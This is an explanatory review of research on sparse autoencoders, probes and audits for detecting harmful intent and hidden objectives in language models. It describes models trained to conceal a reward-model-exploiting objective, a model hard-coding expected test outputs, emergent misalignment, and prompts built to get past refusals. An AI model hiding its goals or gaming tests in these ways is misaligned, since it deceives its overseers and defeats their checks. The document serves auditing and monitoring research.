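A user's intent to cause harm is one of the most important concepts to detect for AI safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs detect it. Their team had released Gemma Scope and invested heavily in SAEs, and wanted to find a practical task on which SAEs could at least compete with simpler methods.

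### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to decide whether a prompt asked a chatbot for help with something harmful. The label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the chatbot would refuse. Some harmful prompts had text added to get past a chatbot's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for a trivial operation on it, such as counting the words. A classifier that relied only on dangerous vocabulary would label these prompts harmful.

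The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a harder test, which drew on different datasets and used disguises absent from the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the harder test because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself. A linear probe can instead use every small difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts, including accidental ones.

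All the classifiers in the table used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. As before, guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC 1.0 | AUC 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though sometimes close after chat training |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
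| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

According to the study's summary, about 20 latents were needed to fit the training data, although in the detailed results five already closed most of the gap. Either way, the sparse probes generalised worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The SAEs' training text accounted for part of their gap to the linear probe. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no replies written by the model. Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap by training them further on real conversations. Training new SAEs on conversations alone worked about equally well. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the training text made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents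 so they could learn something new. Specialized training text had produced more specific latents for a dangerous biology topic, but here about half the gap remained.

### What the reconstruction result adds

Analysts' choice of latents can't explain the remaining gap by itself. Smith and colleagues chose latents in two ways and got similar results. The probe on the reconstruction did not depend on choosing latents, because it could use everything the dictionary had captured.

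An AUC of 0.999 means that the linear probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one of every 1,000 pairs. The probe on the reconstruction does so in about one of every 20. On familiar prompts, using the reconstruction barely reduced performance, so it evidently preserved enough cues to recognise the training disguises but lost part of the signal that generalises to new ones.

Training on conversations reduced the reconstruction's loss on new prompts by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. It had a larger effect on small sets of latents, which suggests that it mainly gathered information the SAE already had into fewer latents. This comparison is tentative because the researchers suspected their measurements were noisy. They also gave just one reconstruction result for each kind of SAE, with no breakdown by L0 or width, so the sparsity rule, limited width, or the way the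 model represents harmful intent could explain the lost information.

Smith and colleagues considered four explanations and guessed that several were true at once. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. The concept may be vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the prompts, though it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalises so well. Harmful intent may also be a simple combination of a few concepts that the SAE learned badly or missed. Finally, the dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as the real ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents does not steer it towards the right ones.

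The reconstruction result suggests that the SAE lost information about harmful intent, rather than merely splitting the concept across many features. If the SAE had preserved all the relevant features, a linear probe on the reconstruction could have combined them, however many there were. But the result does not show that harmful intent is a single feature, because the SAE could have lost parts of many features.

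### Was it a fair test?

Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that sparse probes are a poor test of an SAE. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier using a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a question specific to SAEs. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

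This objection applies to the results for one latent and for 20, but not to the loss in the reconstruction, which concerns the SAE itself. The study's side replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

Another participant in the same discussion suggested that the model might use a concept slightly different from the labellers' idea of harm. A probe trained on the labels would learn the labellers' version, while a latent might capture the model's version and so score worse than the probe. Predicting whether the model will refuse a prompt would be a better test of such a latent. The difference between the two concepts could explain the poor results of single latents, but not why the reconstruction contains less information about the labelled concept than the activations do.

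The comparison favoured linear probes in one respect, because SAEs had helped to clean the data that both methods used. While inspecting SAE latents, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. SAEs were useful here but may not have been necessary, since Kantamneni and colleagues had used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in datasets.

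### What the SAE leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They divided each activation vector into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + r

The SAE's reconstruction is x̂. The matrix B gives the best linear prediction, Bx, of the SAE's error from the activation vector x, and r is the remaining error. As with the medical SAEs, a large Bx suggests that the SAE has missed features that are simple directions.

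In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the total error but left r about the same. Raising L0 reduced r. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

To see whether r contained features that the SAE had not learned, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on r left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on Bx, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They concluded that r probably contains fewer missing features than Bx. But r still affects the language model's predictions, since leaving out either part worsened them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

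A sparsity cut-off could produce this kind of error. Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0.4 and 2 on three tokens, and its latent fires only above 0.5, without shrinkage. The errors are then 0, 0.4 and 0. Because they rise and then fall as the feature gets stronger, a linear prediction fits them badly and much of the error ends up in r. Allowing more active latents would recover some of these weak occurrences, which is consistent with the observed effect of L0. Engels and colleagues suggest instead that r may consist of nonlinear functions of the model's features, and their experiments don't rule out either explanation. A slower method of choosing and scaling the active latents, at the same L0, reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed r.

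The layers they studied in detail include layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where Smith and colleagues looked for harmful intent in the chat version. If the lost information is in r, a wider dictionary may not recover it. Neither study located harmful intent within the error. Researchers could do so by projecting the error alone onto the successful linear probe's direction, then measuring how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts the error accounts for at each width and L0.

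### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

SAEs were more successful in an experiment Anthropic published the same month. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers use during training to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the chatbot on synthetic documents describing all 52, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective.

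| Team | Access | How it found the invented errors | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Prompting and SAE latents | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Prompting, then searching the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

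On Team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviour and looked at which latents fired. One latent responded to text about errors in reward models, and the examples that activated it most strongly led the researcher to the synthetic documents.

The results do not show that SAEs determined which teams succeeded. Team 3 succeeded without them in less time than Team 2, and Team 4 lacked training data as well as SAEs. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search, which looks for documents similar in meaning to a query, could find the same documents as Teams 1 and 2 when given the same prompts. Some other uses of SAEs did better than this search. The audit was also unusually easy for anyone with the training data, because the documents stated the crucial information outright.

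### Persona latents

OpenAI researchers reported a second success later in 2025, in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers used an SAE to compare activations before and after the fine-tuning, and found several latents corresponding to badly behaved characters, or personas. The latent for a toxic persona had the strongest effect on the misbehaviour, and its activity helped predict whether a model would be misaligned.

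Changing the latent changed the behaviour, which is better evidence of the latent's importance than a plausible label. The result also shows that an SAE can capture some broad, safety-relevant concepts, even though most of the supposed reasoning latents turned out to be narrower than their labels.

### Were these concepts common and strong?

Both successes are compatible with a bias towards frequent and strong concepts. In the hidden-objective audit, the synthetic documents made up 0.01% of the pretraining text given to the teams, or about 450 of 4.5 million sequences, which isn't rare for a large SAE. If the SAE's training text had the same mix, and the latent fired on 1% of the tokens in those documents, it would fire on one token in a million overall. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having a latent.

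The invented errors were probably also strongly represented in the activations, because the developers had trained the model on many documents about them and then rewarded it for acting on them. Team 1's prompt, about an AI with concerning behaviour, was close to the subject too. A weaker or less familiar objective might not have activated a latent so readily.

Villains and abusive speakers are common in fiction and on the internet, so an SAE trained on general text has plenty of examples to learn a persona latent from. If a persona affects a model's answers on many unrelated subjects, it must also be active across much of the text that the researchers compare. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the user mentions a particular company, for example, would have few examples in the SAE's training text and would be active in little of the text being compared.

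These arguments are plausible, but the two studies don't test them. Each study describes concepts that an SAE captured, and estimating the bias would also require comparable concepts that the SAE missed.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of cases. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught the models not to admit to them. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

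With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which produced many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit for any group of models.

The one clear exception was one version of the model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAE latents and 8 of 16 when it could see them. Some of these latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the number to 14, and two tools that needed no access to the activations raised it to 15.

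The way the SAE tool selects latents may explain part of its weak performance. It ran 50 general prompts through the model, took the 50 most active latents on each token, and discarded tokens where those latents did not seem to share a theme. Latents for a behaviour that occurs only in special circumstances may not be active on general prompts, and a weakly active latent would not reach the top 50. The filter would also remove a relevant latent if the others on that token were unrelated. These selection steps happen after the SAE is trained, whatever its objective.

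In some cases the investigator failed even though the latents were relevant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE tool reported latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating.

AuditBench did not include linear probes. Training one to detect a hidden behaviour requires examples of that behaviour, and the exercise tested whether an investigator could find the behaviour without being told what to look for. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise gradually from ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces.

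### Discovery and claims of absence

This difference between knowing and not knowing the target is central to Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs as tools for discovery. In discovery, a researcher starts with a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline, and wants a list of concepts as the answer. They argue that the main negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is known in advance, while the successes they cite concern discovery. One of the negative results comes from a test of 500 known concepts on Gemma-2-2B, in which four simpler methods beat the SAE at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning beat it at steering.

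They add that discovery can tolerate unreliable latents. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can label the texts for it directly and check whether the concept predicts the outcome. If the latent missed half the relevant headlines, the new labels will correct the mistake.

This check can't reveal a concept that has no latent, or whose latent never reached the analyst's list. For headlines, that may not matter much, because ten good ideas are useful even if the SAE missed 20 others. It matters more in a safety audit, because people may want to conclude from an unsuccessful search that a model has no dangerous objective.

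The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how often it would have found the problem. Let q be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective. Let s be the probability that the audit finds the objective if there is one. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that the model has a hidden objective after the audit has found nothing is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose q, the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, is 20%. If the audit would find 90% of such objectives, an empty result reduces the probability to 2.4%. If it would find half, the probability is still 11%. If it would find 5%, the probability is 19%, so the empty result provides almost no reassurance.

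The biases of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make some hidden objectives easier to detect than others. An auditor who measures the detection rate on common, strongly represented behaviours would get a number that is too high for rare or weak ones. Repeating the audit may not help either. If a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden objective, and each audit would detect that objective half the time, five independent audits that find nothing would reduce the chance to 0.8%. But five audits with the same SAE are not independent. If the SAE's dictionary has no latent for the objective, all five will probably miss it.

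Peng and colleagues' distinction therefore supports using SAEs to suggest problems, with other methods to confirm them, but not to certify that a model has none. To claim that a model has none, an auditor would need to run tests with planted objectives as rare and as weakly represented as the ones they fear, and to use other methods that don't depend on the same dictionary.

Marks argues for a third use, which is controlling a known part of a model's processing when no data isolate it. He estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unexpected problems, and he thinks more comes from this kind of control. In the Bias in Bios experiment, a person can switch off latents whose labels mention gender without needing biographies that separate gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well there, and another commenter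 doubted that researchers would often be unable to collect suitable data. Like discovery, this use is limited to concepts for which the dictionary has latents.

### Laboratory practice in 2026

Google DeepMind's team deprioritized fundamental SAE research after the harmful-intent study, though it kept SAEs as one of its tools. The decision also reflected absorption, poor sensitivity and disappointing results on other practical tasks. In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved more broadly away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards solving particular safety problems.

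Linear probes suit some of these problems. Smith and colleagues were impressed by how well the probes detected harmful intent and suggested using them as monitors that need little compute. They also cited work by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, quickly enough for real-time monitoring. Researchers can collect labelled examples of these known forms of misbehaviour, so the probes' need for labels is not a disadvantage.

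Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed mainly to break models into interpretable components and describe how they work together, but now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

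According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools for this kind of translation, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One of these translation methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description:

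activation vector → text → reconstructed activation vector

Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their main examples with other methods. On an automated benchmark, investigators given these descriptions also beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without the model's training data, whereas finding the training documents was the decisive step in the 2025 audit.

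The new method has no fixed dictionary and no limit on active latents, so it avoids the sparsity rules that turn off weak latents or make one latent absorb another. But it still learns by reconstruction, and a description of limited length must omit something, so training could again favour common and strong concepts. Training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description of an activation vector could be wrong as well as incomplete.

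Anthropic is still working on SAEs. Its June 2026 research update includes work on SAEs for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, similar to the passage averages that helped detect backtracking. In October, Anthropic described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. The map needs no dictionary of sparse latents, so auditors could use it to look for concepts that an SAE has missed.
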